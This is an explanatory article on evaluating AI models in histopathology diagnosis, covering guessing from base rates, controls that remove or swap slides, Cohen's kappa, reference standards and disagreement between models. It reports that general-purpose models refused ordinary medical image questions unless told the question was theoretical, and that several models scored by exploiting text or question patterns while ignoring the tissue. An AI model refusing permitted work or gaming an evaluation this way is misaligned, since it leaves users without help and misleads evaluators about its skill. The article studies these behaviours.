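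These results cannot be compared directly with Leiman's 30%, because Lems and colleagues measured how closely the wording of an answer resembled the correct one, rather than counting correct diagnoses. Their cases were also easier than routine work in that they included only diseases that a pathologist could diagnose from routinely stained slides.

Lems and colleagues told the models that the question was theoretical and would have no clinical consequences, because safety rules could otherwise stop a general-purpose model from interpreting a medical image. They also told the models that the lesion might not be a tumour, because the models had concentrated on tumours in a pilot study without that reminder. A team that uploads a picture and asks only for a diagnosis may get refusals and incorrect cancer diagnoses, both of which would reduce agreement with a pathologist.

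GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than a year old when Leiman gave her interview, and newer versions had also replaced the models in the breast study. General-purpose models have improved quickly, so the latest ones may well do better than the models tested.

### Systems that detect cancer

The most impressive results for pathology-trained systems usually come from yes-or-no questions. Vorontsov and colleagues asked PRISM2 whether slides showed invasive cancer, cancer that has spread into the surrounding tissue. They compared it with three commercial detectors from Paige, which employs several of the researchers. Without extra training for the task, PRISM2 matched the detectors for prostate and breast tissue and did better than the one for lymph nodes from breast cancer patients.

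Vorontsov and colleagues also tested PRISM2 on cancers from 16 parts of the body, after fitting a simple classifier to its embeddings. Given a random slide with cancer and a random slide without, PRISM2 would rank the one with cancer as more suspicious about 97% of the time, or about 96% for the rarer cancers. PRISM2 can answer questions, but they used questions and answers mainly to train it and do not intend it as a chatbot.

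Rienda and colleagues tested another detector, Paige Pan Cancer, which labels each slide either "suspicious" or "not suspicious". They used one slide from each of 62 cases. On biopsies, it flagged 93.3% of the cancers (its sensitivity) and cleared 87.5% of the cases without cancer (its specificity). On surgical material, for which Paige does not recommend it, the figures were 94.7% and 75.0%. The paper reports 56 correct results in total, but the results for its two groups add up to 55, or 88.7%.

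The software may have reached one of those correct answers for the wrong reason. A pathologist had found no cancer in a prostate removed after radiotherapy, but the software flagged the slide. Antibody stains then revealed a cancer about a millimetre across, and the laboratory amended its report. But the software had placed its marker over harmless glands in a different spot.

Dippel and colleagues also tested detection, using digestive tract biopsies, in work that Cheng summarized. The models had no specific training on the uncommon diseases involved. They succeeded if they picked out abnormal tissue, which is useful for deciding what a pathologist should examine first, but the pathologist must still identify the disease.

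### From detecting cancer to naming a disease

Accuracy figures are not comparable between tasks that offer different numbers of possible answers. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question, 7% of the time with the 14 diagnoses in the sarcoma study, and less than 1% of the time with the 130 in DALPHIN. Open diagnosis provides no list of answers to choose from.

In *Towards reliable morphological subtyping and cancer detection on Barrett's esophagus pathology*, Kazemi, Saueressig and colleagues (2026) compared nineteen pathology-trained models on a narrow task and a slightly broader one, using the same 3,528 slides from 790 patients. In Barrett's oesophagus, the lining of the lower gullet changes to resemble that of the intestine. Some patients then develop dysplasia, a precancerous change, and eventually cancer. A combination of five models was right on 95.9% of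 slides when deciding only whether there was cancer. The best combination was right on 79.5% when sorting slides into normal tissue, Barrett's without dysplasia, Barrett's with dysplasia, and cancer.

Much of that drop comes from how rare cancer was. Only 6.5% of the slides showed it, so a program that always answered "no cancer" would have been right 93.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was almost the same for the two tasks (0.673 and 0.651).

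The combined models had the most difficulty with dysplasia, in the middle of the range. Maier (2026) points out in *Nineteen Foundation Models and Barrett's Esophagus* that they recognised 84% of slides showing Barrett's without dysplasia but only 52% of those with dysplasia. They missed the dysplasia in about a quarter of these slides and called another fifth cancer. Pathologists disagree most about dysplasia too, so some of the reference diagnoses may be wrong. Maier adds that the researchers chose the five models by their results on the same data they used to test the combination, which tends to inflate its score.

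The nineteen models also agreed with one another more than they agreed with the pathologists, so they often made the same mistakes. If Leiman's two models gave the same diagnosis, that would support it less than two independent opinions would.

The choice of possible answers also affects performance. In *PathLang*, Cheng, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested nine models trained on medical images and text. They kept the scans the same but changed the list of written diagnoses each model had to choose from. Performance could change a good deal when they reworded a diagnosis without altering its meaning, and it fell when they added diagnoses from other organs. This suggests that naming the organ helps partly because it rules out most of the wrong answers.

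A short list can also hide differences between models. On DALPHIN's multiple-choice questions, all three models scored between 74% and 78%, even though PathChat+ was clearly better at naming diseases without a list. Some of the multiple-choice questions tested general medical knowledge, which would also have helped the chatbots.

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation*, came much closer to open diagnosis from a whole scan. They ran a competition in which each system received only a scan and had to write a short report giving the organ, the procedure, the diagnosis and, where relevant, the grade. The 24 teams that submitted results could train their systems on 8,494 scans with reports. The winner scored 0.84 out of 1 on a combination of measures of how similar its reports were to the reference reports.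 The weakest team that entered both rounds scored 0.40, so training on tissue scans does not guarantee a good system.

The best of these scores make an image-only test look much more promising than Leiman's 8% does, but they measure similarity rather than the percentage of correct diagnoses. The competition was also easier than routine work because it covered only seven organs and Lee and colleagues left out cases with uncertain diagnoses.

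Their results for one prostate biopsy show how much answers can differ and still be scored as similar to the pathologist's. Cancer made up 5% of the tissue. Of ten systems, three gave the right diagnosis and grade but put the amount of cancer at 15%, 50% and 90%. Another three found the cancer but graded it wrongly, and the other four reported no tumour. A lenient judge might count six of the ten answers as full or partial agreement, and a strict judge might count none.

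Lee and colleagues also found that the systems tended to give a definite diagnosis where a pathologist had left the diagnosis open. In breast biopsies, for example, they often reported an early form of cancer when the pathologist had seen only a borderline change.

### What two unnamed models can say about "AI"

Leiman's models apparently had to name whatever disease was present in a sample from any organ. Her 8% figure is therefore not comparable to the roughly 90% that a cancer detector might achieve, or to the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question.

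How surprising the 8% is depends on the models and the images they received. It would be unsurprising for a chatbot given only a shrunken overview, because the nuclei would not be visible and GPT-5 struggled to recognise organs even with close-ups. But the best systems in the competition did well without knowing the organ, so 8% would be surprisingly low for a pathology-trained system that had processed every tile. Such a result would suggest unusual samples, strict marking or a technical fault.

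The one clue in the interview is that the models could use clinical data and the name of the organ. A chatbot or PathChat+ can do this, but a simple detector such as Paige Pan Cancer cannot. Together with the low image-only figure, this makes it more likely that the study used general-purpose models, but that is only a guess.

Two models would be a poor sample of the rest even if they were chatbots. Of the six models in the breast study, Gemini and ChatGPT had a mean accuracy of 92%, while Grok and Claude Opus had a mean of less than 58%. A researcher who had tested only one of these pairs could have published its mean as the accuracy of "AI".

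Leiman's figures justify warning doctors against uploading a scan to whichever model is available, but a laboratory considering a particular system cannot use them to predict how that system would perform.

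## Deciding what the model is told about the patient

Leiman's main result is that agreement with the pathologist rose from 8% to 30% when the researchers named the organ, and to 43% when they added clinical data from the referral. The percentages don't show why agreement rose. The added facts may have helped the models interpret the tissue, as they help a pathologist, or the models may have largely ignored the tissue and named the most common diagnosis for that organ and complaint.

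A model that uses the patient's history to interpret tissue better could be a useful second reader, but a laboratory would want to know whether the model is doing that or just guessing the diagnosis from the history. Such a guess adds almost nothing, since the doctor who wrote the referral could have made it without a biopsy.

### How context can help to interpret tissue

The same appearance under the microscope can mean different things in different patients. *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis* (Ferrara, Argenyi and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of spitzoid lesions, a type of skin growth. Pathologists tend to diagnose almost all of these lesions in children as harmless moles, but many of those in adults as melanoma, a cancer of pigment cells.

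Figures for age show why this reasoning can be sound. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists reviewed 792 skin lesions that doctors at eight German hospitals had suspected of being melanoma. The panel found 89 naevi (moles) and 6 melanomas among patients under 35, and 44 naevi and 111 melanomas among those over 74.

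Suppose a slide shows a feature three times as common in melanomas as in naevi (an invented figure). Leaving other diagnoses aside, the feature triples the odds of melanoma. In the younger group the odds rise from 6:89 to 18:89, and the probability from 6% to 17%. In the older group the odds rise from 111:44 to 333:44, and the probability from 72% to 88%. The slide matters in both groups, but a pathologist would still be right to lean towards a naevus in a young patient and a melanoma in an old one, even if the two slides looked identical.

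Telling the model which organ the tissue came from rules out many wrong answers, and other models besides GPT-5 have trouble recognising the organ from the image. Moonemans and colleagues gave shrunken overviews of slides to two versions of MedGemma, a general medical model, and asked which organ or tissue they showed. The better version scored 0.48 out of 1, with partial credit for near misses, while a model the researchers had trained on whole scans scored 0.91.

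### Scoring well without the slide

Under the guessing explanation, the model needs no skill with images. Suppose 45% of a laboratory's colon samples are adenomas, a common kind of polyp. A model that answers "adenoma" for every colon sample will agree with the pathologist 45% of the time, but it will miss every colon cancer.

The same trick works across several organs. All the numbers in this table are invented.

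| Organ | Samples | Commonest diagnosis | Samples with that diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 40 | Adenoma | 18 (45%) |
| Stomach | 40 | Chronic gastritis | 16 (40%) |
| Skin | 40 | Naevus | 12 (30%) |
| Breast | 40 | Fibroadenoma | 8 (20%) |
| Uterus | 40 | Endometrial polyp | 6 (15%) |
| All | 200 | | 60 (30%) |

A model given no information about a sample does best by answering "adenoma" every time, which is right for 18 of the 200 samples, or 9%. If it is told the organ, it can answer with the most common diagnosis for that organ, which is right for 60 samples, or 30%.

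Clinical data improve the guesses further. Suppose 22 of the 40 colon patients had a visible polyp, including all 18 with adenomas, and the other 18 had chronic diarrhoea, 8 of them because of ulcerative colitis. A model that answers "adenoma" for polyps and "ulcerative colitis" for diarrhoea would get 26 of the 40 right instead of 18. Another 18 correct guesses across the other four organs would bring the total to 86 of 200, or 43%.

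These proportions come close to Leiman's by design, so they show only that pure guessing could produce her pattern. But guessing can also match experts' diagnoses of real patients. In the German skin study, always answering "naevus" would have matched the expert panel in 47% of cases, naming the most common diagnosis for the patient's age group in 52%, and repeating the dermatologist's suspected diagnosis from before the biopsy in about 67%. The study had only four categories, which makes guessing much easier than in an open diagnosis.

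That last strategy is copying, and Leiman's models may have been able to use it too. A referral often includes the disease that the treating doctor suspects, but Leiman doesn't say whether the researchers gave this to the models. If they did, the 43% partly measures how often the treating doctor was right.

The suspected diagnosis can also affect the reference standard. Haggenmüller and colleagues found that the dermatologists agreed with their own hospital's pathologist in 72% of cases, more often than with the panel, possibly because the local pathologist had access to the dermatologist's opinion. If a pathologist and a model both read the same referral, a misleading line in it could lead them to the same wrong diagnosis, which would count as agreement.

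### Controls that separate interpretation from guessing

Researchers can find out what a model relies on by changing either the image or the text and keeping the other the same. There are four common ways to do this.

| Control | What the model receives | Result if it relies on the image | Result if it relies on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | Referral data alone | Agreement falls sharply | Agreement hardly changes |
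| Blank image | Referral data and an empty picture | Agreement falls sharply | Agreement hardly changes |
| Another patient's slide | Referral data and a slide showing a different disease | The answer changes to fit the slide | The answer stays the same |
| Misleading referral data | The right slide with text that points to a different disease | The answer stays the same | The answer changes to fit the text |

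The simplest control is to submit the same text again without the scan, which would have taken Leiman's team very little effort. The difference between the two scores is what the image contributed. If the models had agreed with the pathologist in 41% of cases from the organ and clinical data alone, the image would have added 2 percentage points. If they had agreed in 15%, it would have added 28. The 30% result needs its own control, in which the models are told the organ but given no image.

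A blank image is useful because some models refuse to answer, or answer in a different style, when an image is missing. A good model would point out that the image is blank.

Swapping slides takes more care. The replacement should come from the same organ, because a model might detect the mismatch between a stomach slide and a referral about a breast lump. It must also show a different disease, because otherwise the same answer would be correct for both slides.

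Some referrals are wrong, and misleading text tests how a model handles them. A model can pass without ignoring the text, since a strong history should affect the diagnosis when the slide is ambiguous. But the model should keep to its diagnosis when the tissue is clear.

Leiman mentions none of these controls in the short RT interview. The researchers may have run some of them, but without their results the rise from 8% to 43% fits both explanations.

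### Tests with the slide removed or swapped

*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (September 2026) applied such a control to 17 models, using 129 scans of lymph nodes. The researchers asked each model whether cancer had spread to the node under three conditions: with a blank image, with the whole slide, and with the area that a human expert had marked as the lesion. A model that uses the image should do better with the slide than with the blank, and better still with the marked area.

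Most of the models gave the same answers in all three conditions. The lesion condition is especially strong evidence against them, because it rules out the explanation that they missed a small tumour in a huge scan. The failure affected models that work on tiles, models that take whole slides, models trained to reason step by step, and agents that choose where to look.

A model that repeats one answer can still score well if that answer is common, as "no cancer" was in the Barrett's study.

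The researchers then built a much larger test from pathology reports and removed the questions that general-purpose models tended to answer correctly from the wording alone, which left 13,717. WSI-LLaVA, an assistant built for whole slides, was right 46.6% of the time with the slide and 43.4% with a blank image. For SlideChat, a similar assistant, the figures were 44.7% and 41.0%. On a separate set of questions, four of the eight models that work on tiles did worse with the slide than without it, but another, EAGLE, improved from 42.8% without the slide to 55.6% with it, so some pathology-trained models do use the tissue.

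In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, several of the same researchers (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested SlideChat more closely with 1,227 multiple-choice questions. It answered 74.82% correctly with the patient's slide and 74.41% without it, a difference of five questions. Giving it another patient's slide made no measurable difference, even on questions about the grade or stage of a tumour.

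Zhang and colleagues conclude that about 31 percentage points of this score came from patterns in the questions and answers used to train SlideChat. General medical knowledge contributed little. Before any training on pathology, the language model inside SlideChat answered 43.5% of the questions correctly without a slide, barely better than the 40.7% it would have got by always choosing the most common answer letter. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the above", SlideChat usually chose one of the wrong diagnoses, and its score fell below 40.7%.

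This is strong evidence about multiple-choice tests but weaker evidence about Leiman's models. A chatbot that had never trained on those questions could not exploit their patterns, and an open diagnosis has no list of options to exploit. Some evidence also suggests that chatbots use images when they have little else to go on. In the breast study, mean accuracy fell to coin-toss level when the researchers replaced the tissue images with maps of nuclei, which would not have happened if the models had been ignoring the images.

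A chatbot may make little use of the image when text offers an easier route to the answer. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested this on 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. From the X-ray alone, OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly told normal from abnormal in 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With text alone it was right in 83% of cases, and adding the X-ray did not change its overall accuracy.

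The swaps gave a more striking result. When the researchers kept the text but substituted an X-ray with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's answers still matched the original patient's diagnosis in 82% of cases. When they kept the X-ray but substituted text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, its answers matched the original patient's diagnosis in only 18%. The results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro were almost identical. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

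The experiment used X-rays rather than tissue scans, and the text was unusually informative. Restrepo and colleagues describe it sometimes as clinical history and sometimes as the radiology report, which can contain a radiologist's findings. It is reasonable for a model to rely more on an expert's findings than on its own poor interpretation of an image. It should rely less on a patient's age and symptoms, and the experiment does not show how much the models would have relied on them.

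*Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT‐4.0 in Histopathological Analysis of Gliomas* tested ChatGPT and Gemini on 25 brain tumour cases, each with a written description and images. Without the images, ChatGPT usually listed possible diagnoses rather than giving a single one. Gemini gave the same diagnoses with or without the images. The written descriptions covered the appearance of the tissue, so Gemini could reach a diagnosis from the text alone. Leiman's two models may have differed in the same way, so each would need its own control.

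These tests make it quite likely that guessing accounted for a good part of the rise that Leiman reported. Her models scored only 8% when given an unlabelled image alone, and other models have often followed the text when they had both. But the image may still have helped once the models knew the organ, and without the text-only results, no one can say how much of the rise was guesswork.

### Training a model to use the slide

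*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* treats knowledge of how common diseases are as a legitimate part of diagnosis, and pathologists rely on it too. But guessing from these base rates alone is a fault, because the guess will be wrong for patients with something unexpected, who have the most to gain from a biopsy.

The researchers therefore tried to make a model rely more on the slide without removing its knowledge of base rates. They paired slides from different patients who had the same type of cancer and were treated at the same hospital, but whose reports gave opposite answers to one question. For example, one report on a breast tumour might record necrosis, or dead tissue, as present and the other as absent. A model that ignores the slides will favour the same answer for both. The training rewarded the model for assigning each answer a higher probability on the slide where it was true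 than on the other slide.

On the 13,717 questions, the resulting model, PairSlide, was right 67% of the time with the slide and 58% with a blank image. Having the slide raised its accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points, compared with 3 or 4 for the two earlier assistants. When PairSlide gave different answers to two paired slides, it matched the answers to the correct slides about 66% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That is an improvement, but PairSlide is still far from reading tissue reliably. The same researchers designed both the model and the test.

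Paired slides would also be a good test for a laboratory to run. It could pick 50 pairs from its archive with the same organ, age group and complaint but different diagnoses. A model that relied only on the matching details would be right for at most one slide in each pair.

### What clinical history does for pathologists

The best argument for giving a model the information in the referral is that pathologists normally have it and use it when they look at a slide. An image-only test therefore does not represent practice, and it would be unfair to compare a model's image-only score with the work of a pathologist who knew the organ, the patient's age and the reason for the biopsy.

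Ferrara and colleagues measured how much clinical information helps pathologists. Ten pathologists diagnosed 99 suspicious skin lesions in five steps. They began with the slide alone, then received, in order, the patient's age and sex along with the site of the lesion, the clinical diagnosis, a photograph, and a magnified image of the skin surface. All ten agreed on 36 lesions at the start and on 51 at the end. Cohen's kappa, extended to several readers, rose from 0.57 to 0.67.

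Most of the benefit came from the simplest facts, which were the patient's age and sex and the site of the lesion. The pathologists changed a diagnosis 87 times, and 49 of the changes followed this information. The number of "unknown" answers fell from 32 to 9 at the same step. The clinical diagnosis led to only 8 changes. In one case, a lesion on the leg of a 20-year-old woman, three of the ten pathologists diagnosed melanoma from the slide alone, but all ten called it benign once they had all the information.

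These figures measure agreement, and the study had no independent way to establish who was right. Ten people who receive the same hint may agree more often because it is helpful or because it misleads them all. They may also have changed some answers because they had another chance to think.

Even so, the pathologists needed context far less than Leiman's models did to reach agreement. At least seven of the ten pathologists agreed on 89 of the 99 lesions before they knew anything about the patients, and on 91 at the end, after context had settled some doubtful cases. Leiman's models reached less than a fifth of their final agreement from the image alone. However, the pathologists could agree more easily because the researchers grouped their diagnoses into melanoma, naevus and "unknown" before comparing them.

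Clinical history does not always improve agreement between pathologists. In *Evaluation of a Probability-Based Predictive Tool on Pathologist Agreement*, four veterinary pathologists examined bladder tissue on glass slides. Their overall agreement was 0.37 both with and without the animal's details and history. With this information, agreement on cystitis, an inflammation of the bladder, rose from poor to 0.69, while agreement on tumours stayed at 0.69. This may be because pathologists can recognise a tumour from its cells but classify inflammation more easily when they know the symptoms.

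Studies of radiologists have similarly mixed results. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, a systematic review, includes one experiment in which seven readers detected subtle fractures significantly more accurately when they knew where the patient had been hurt. In another, five readers did no better on 247 chest X-rays when they had the patients' histories. Telling readers where to look seems to help more than giving them general background.

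### When context misleads pathologists

The clearest evidence of bias comes from a randomised trial of second opinions. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore and colleagues, 2022), 149 skin pathologists diagnosed sets of 18 biopsies without any earlier opinion. At least a year later, they diagnosed the same slides again. For a random subset, they also received another pathologist's diagnosis, which was always either more severe or less severe than their own first diagnosis.

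The pathologists moved towards the earlier opinion. Compared with when they had no earlier opinion, they were 52% more likely to make their own diagnosis more severe if the earlier one was more severe, and 38% more likely to make it less severe if the earlier one was less severe. Pathologists who had claimed that earlier diagnoses did not influence them showed similar trends.

The earlier opinion also led some pathologists to change correct diagnoses. According to MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*, when pathologists had been right the first time, seeing a more severe opinion nearly doubled the chance that they would switch to a more severe diagnosis. The researchers recommended withholding the first opinion to get an independent second one.

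Another pathologist's diagnosis of the same slide is much more persuasive than a patient's age, so the trial does not show that ordinary referral data do this much harm. The trial is more relevant to referrals that name a suspected disease.

### Which facts to supply

The research on pathologists suggests treating facts and opinions differently. A laboratory could first give a model the image with the organ, the patient's age and sex, and the symptoms, and record its diagnosis. It could then repeat the test in a new conversation with the suspected diagnosis added and see whether the answer changes. A match with the pathologist's diagnosis in the first round would be better evidence that the model reached its diagnosis independently, though a text-only run would still be needed to rule out guessing from the text.

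Irrelevant patient history can lower a model's accuracy. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five irrelevant earlier reports, such as a knee X-ray or a brain scan, to each chest X-ray case. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, but that of LLaVA 1.5, a smaller and older model, fell from 79% to 66%. A laboratory that connects a model to a patient's whole record should therefore test it with whole records, because it may not perform as well as it did with a two-line referral.

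Relevant information can also have a smaller effect than Leiman found. *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* tested general-purpose models on radiology cases. For 101 liver cases, adding the history and laboratory results raised the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-R1, from 68.3% to 76.2%, a gain that could be due to chance. That model was already right in most cases, so it had less room to improve than one starting from 8%.

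Real referrals are often less helpful than those carefully prepared for a test. *A Retrospective Analysis of Concordance Between Clinical and Histopathologic Diagnoses*, a study of oral biopsies in Nepal, stresses that the treating doctor is responsible for giving the pathologist adequate information. If researchers fill the gaps in a referral before giving it to a model, they will overestimate how well the model would do with the original. The fairest comparison gives the model the same referral the pathologist received, including blank fields and any mistakes.

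## Deciding what counts as a correct answer

Leiman's percentages in the RT interview measure how often the models agreed with a pathologist, not how often they were right. When the pathologist's report is wrong, a model loses a mark for the correct diagnosis and gains one for making the same mistake.

Reports are wrong often enough to matter. In the German skin study by Haggenmüller and colleagues, the panel of eight experts rejected the hospital pathologist's diagnosis for 118 of 792 lesions, or 14.9%. If the panel was right every time, a perfect model would have scored only 85.1% against the hospital reports. Mistaken reports might lower a good model's score by 15 percentage points on difficult material, but they could hardly explain why 57% of the answers failed to match even in the best of Leiman's three modes.

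### How often pathologists disagree

In the American B-Path study, 115 pathologists diagnosed breast biopsies from a collection of 240, with one slide per case. A panel of three specialists had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for each biopsy. The pathologists matched the panel in 75% of their 6,900 diagnoses. They recognised invasive cancer 96% of the time, but matched the panel on only 48% of cases of atypia, in which the cells look abnormal but are not cancerous.

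The researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases. According to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, they later estimated that the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses in the mix found among women in their fifties. The panel would confirm about 97% of diagnoses of benign tissue without atypia, but downgrade more than half of those of atypia. The researchers wrote that for such borderline lesions "there is not always a 'right' or 'wrong' diagnosis".

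Pathologists disagree more about growths of the skin's pigment cells. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, gave 187 pathologists slides from another collection of 240 biopsies. The researchers sorted the diagnoses into five classes by the treatment each would call for. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists diagnosed the same slides again without being told they had seen them before.

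| Class | Example | Pathologists matched the panel | Pathologists repeated their own diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary mole | 92% | 77% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 35% |
| III | Melanoma that has not invaded | 40% | 60% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% |

The pathologists put a slide in the same class both times in 67% of cases, so a model's score against one pathologist's reports would change somewhat if that pathologist wrote them again. The slides in this collection were unusually difficult. Elmore and colleagues estimate that a panel would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses in everyday practice, where most such lesions are harmless moles.

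Experts disagree too. All eight members of the German panel gave the same diagnosis for 53.5% of lesions, but for only 10 of the 73 non-invasive melanomas.

Some disagreements over a diagnosis are dangerous. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, two specialists at a melanoma unit reviewed 121 pigment-cell lesions and disagreed with the original diagnosis in 68 cases. They changed five diagnoses from a harmless naevus to melanoma. Lesions that reach such a unit are probably harder to diagnose than average, and the specialists also had clinical findings to help them.

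Some specialised models agree with pathologists about as well as pathologists agree with one another, as the AI models did in the Kurdistan study. *AI Algorithm for Lung Adenocarcinoma Pattern Quantification (PATQUANT)* compared a model with 13 lung specialists on the main growth pattern in 283 areas of tumour. On average, the model agreed with the other readers better than 8 of the 13 specialists did. Other models agree less well. In *HistoBreastCAD*, two readers agreed on 66% of 95 breast images (kappa 0.51), but kappa between the models and the readers was 0.21 to 0.32. Leiman gives no figure for agreement between pathologists on her samples.

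### Calculating kappa

Two readers who call most slides benign will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model and a pathologist each classify the same 200 cases as benign or malignant. These numbers are invented.

| | Pathologist: malignant | Pathologist: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: malignant | 45 | 15 | 60 |
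| Model: benign | 15 | 125 | 140 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

They agree on 45 + 125 = 170 cases, so observed agreement is 170 ÷ 200 = 0.85. Each calls 30% of cases malignant and 70% benign. If they had given those answers at random, both would have said "malignant" in 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of cases and "benign" in 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64.

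*Can Dermoscopy Be Used to Predict if a Melanoma Is In Situ* sets out the usual verbal scale, on which a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8 is "substantial" agreement. But if the pathologist is right, this model missed 15 of the 60 cancers. Kappa also penalizes missed cancers and false alarms equally.

A higher percentage agreement can come with a lower kappa. In *Towards a New Standard*, two pathologists evaluated images of breast tissue from cancer operations. They agreed 97.3% of the time on whether there was a tumour, for a kappa of 0.942. They agreed 98.6% of the time on whether the specimen was suitable for assessment, but kappa was only 0.651. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 53% for the tumour question but about 96% for suitability, presumably because nearly every specimen was suitable.

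Kappa does not correct for informed guessing, such as naming the most common disease of the organ. In the invented laboratory with five organs, a model that guessed this way without using the slides was right for 30% of 200 samples. Chance agreement was only about 6%, because the model spread its guesses over five diagnoses that were each fairly rare in the whole set. Its kappa would be about 0.26, or "fair" agreement.

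Leiman's percentages are not enough to calculate kappa. Her team would first have to sort the answers into fixed categories, such as benign, malignant and no diagnosis.

### Possible reference standards

A single routine report is not the only possible reference standard, but every alternative costs more and has gaps of its own.

| Reference standard | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One routine report | Almost nothing, since the laboratory already has it | One pathologist's mistakes |
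| A panel of pathologists | Many hours of specialists' time | Mistakes the members share, and anything the slides do not show |
| Extra stains or genetic tests | Money, time and some of the tissue | Diseases the test was not designed to detect |
| The patient's later course | Months or years of follow-up | What a lesion would have done if nobody had removed it |

A routine report has the advantage that the pathologist who wrote it could examine all the slides and order more stains. The German panel worked from one routinely stained slide per lesion, without antibody stains, so the hospital pathologist may have been right in some of the 118 disputed cases. The panel was unanimous in only 11 of them. The hospital that agreed with the panel most often, in 94.3% of cases, routinely used antibody stains on suspicious lesions and had a second pathologist check every melanoma.

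Panels are also hard to assemble. Haggenmüller and colleagues invited 18 experts, of whom 12 started and 8 diagnosed every lesion. For 72 lesions, fewer than five of the eight agreed on a diagnosis, so the most experienced member decided alone. That pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any other member, and the final reference standard lists 37 of the 72 lesions as invasive melanomas. A different tie-breaker might well have changed some models' scores.

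Some researchers leave out the cases that a panel can't settle. *Accuracy of human epidermal growth factor receptor 2 (HER2) immunohistochemistry scoring* excluded 16 of 500 breast cancer samples because three pathologists could not score them or reach a majority. Few samples were lost, and many of those had too little tumour or poor images, but *Validation of Digital Cytology for Primary Diagnosis* warns that excluding disputed cases can inflate agreement. In *Diagnostic impact and reproducibility of p53 immunohistochemistry in Barrett's oesophagus*, a Dutch panel kept them. Disputed slides went to four more pathologists, and the panel recorded any that remained unresolved as equivocal. A model that gives a confident diagnosis for an equivocal slide should not get full credit.

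Reference standards can also differ between hospitals, so a model may seem to do worse at a new hospital only because the pathologist there grades differently. In *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, one lead pathologist therefore regraded some slides from every group of patients.

Genetic tests can settle questions that a slide leaves open. HER2 is a protein that some breast cancers make in large amounts, often because they have extra copies of its gene. Pathologists stain the tumour for HER2 and score it 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+. A score of 2+ is equivocal and generally requires a test of the gene itself. *Deep learning based automated HER2 score prediction using immunohistochemistry histopathological images* compared its model's scores only with those two pathologists had agreed on. A model could match every one of those scores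 without showing which 2+ patients have extra copies of the gene.

What happens to a patient later is the most direct evidence of whether a diagnosis mattered. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* used ten breast biopsies on which a local group had failed to agree about atypia. In all ten patients, doctors later removed more tissue and found no atypia or cancer, and the first yearly mammogram was normal. The biopsies are therefore unlikely to have missed a cancer, but some patients may have had atypia that the biopsy removed completely. PATQUANT also used patients' outcomes, and its developers report that the model predicted risk better than conventional grading.

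### Disagreement between AI models

AI models disagree with one another, as pathologists do, so a laboratory cannot avoid disagreement just by using AI. Friends of Cancer Research, an American non-profit organisation, ran ten independently developed models on the same 1,124 scans from 733 breast cancer patients. Three breast pathologists scored HER2 on the same material.

McKelvey, Torres-Saavedra and colleagues report in *Agreement Across 10 Artificial Intelligence Models* that a typical pair of models gave the same HER2 score 65.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. A typical pair of pathologists did so 70.4% of the time, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *HER2 Scoring Interpretation Concordance Across Computational Pathology Models*. Models agreed with pathologists roughly 65% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

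A typical pair of models gave different scores to about 35% of the tumours, so at least one of the two must have been wrong about each of those tumours. The project could not establish which one, because there is no accepted reference standard for low levels of HER2.

The models did much better at separating 3+ from everything else, with 97.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.86. Much of that agreement came from tumours that were clearly not 3+. When one model gave a 3+, another agreed 88% of the time, compared with 60% for a 1+.

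The models also largely agreed on how many cancer cells a scan contained, so their disagreements were probably about how strongly the cells had stained. Friends of Cancer Research's *New Digital PATH Project Manuscript Describes Agreement* quotes Roberto Salgado, a member of the project's working group, who thinks differences in how developers designed the models contributed to the disagreements. Of the ten models, seven used only the HER2 stain, two used only the routine stain, and one used both.

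These disagreements can affect treatment, because models and pathologists agree least on the faintest stains, which can now decide whether a patient is eligible for a HER2-targeted drug. Precision Medicine Online's *AI Tools Stumped By HER2-Low Breast Cancer Just Like Pathologists, Study Finds* explains that these drugs used to require a score of 3+, or 2+ with a positive gene test. American regulators have also allowed one of them, Enhertu, for some patients with a score of 1+ since 2022, and for some whose tumours score 0 but show faint staining since 2025.

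Leiman does not report how often her two models gave the same diagnosis, which would have been easy to count and needed no reference standard.

### Marking answers in words

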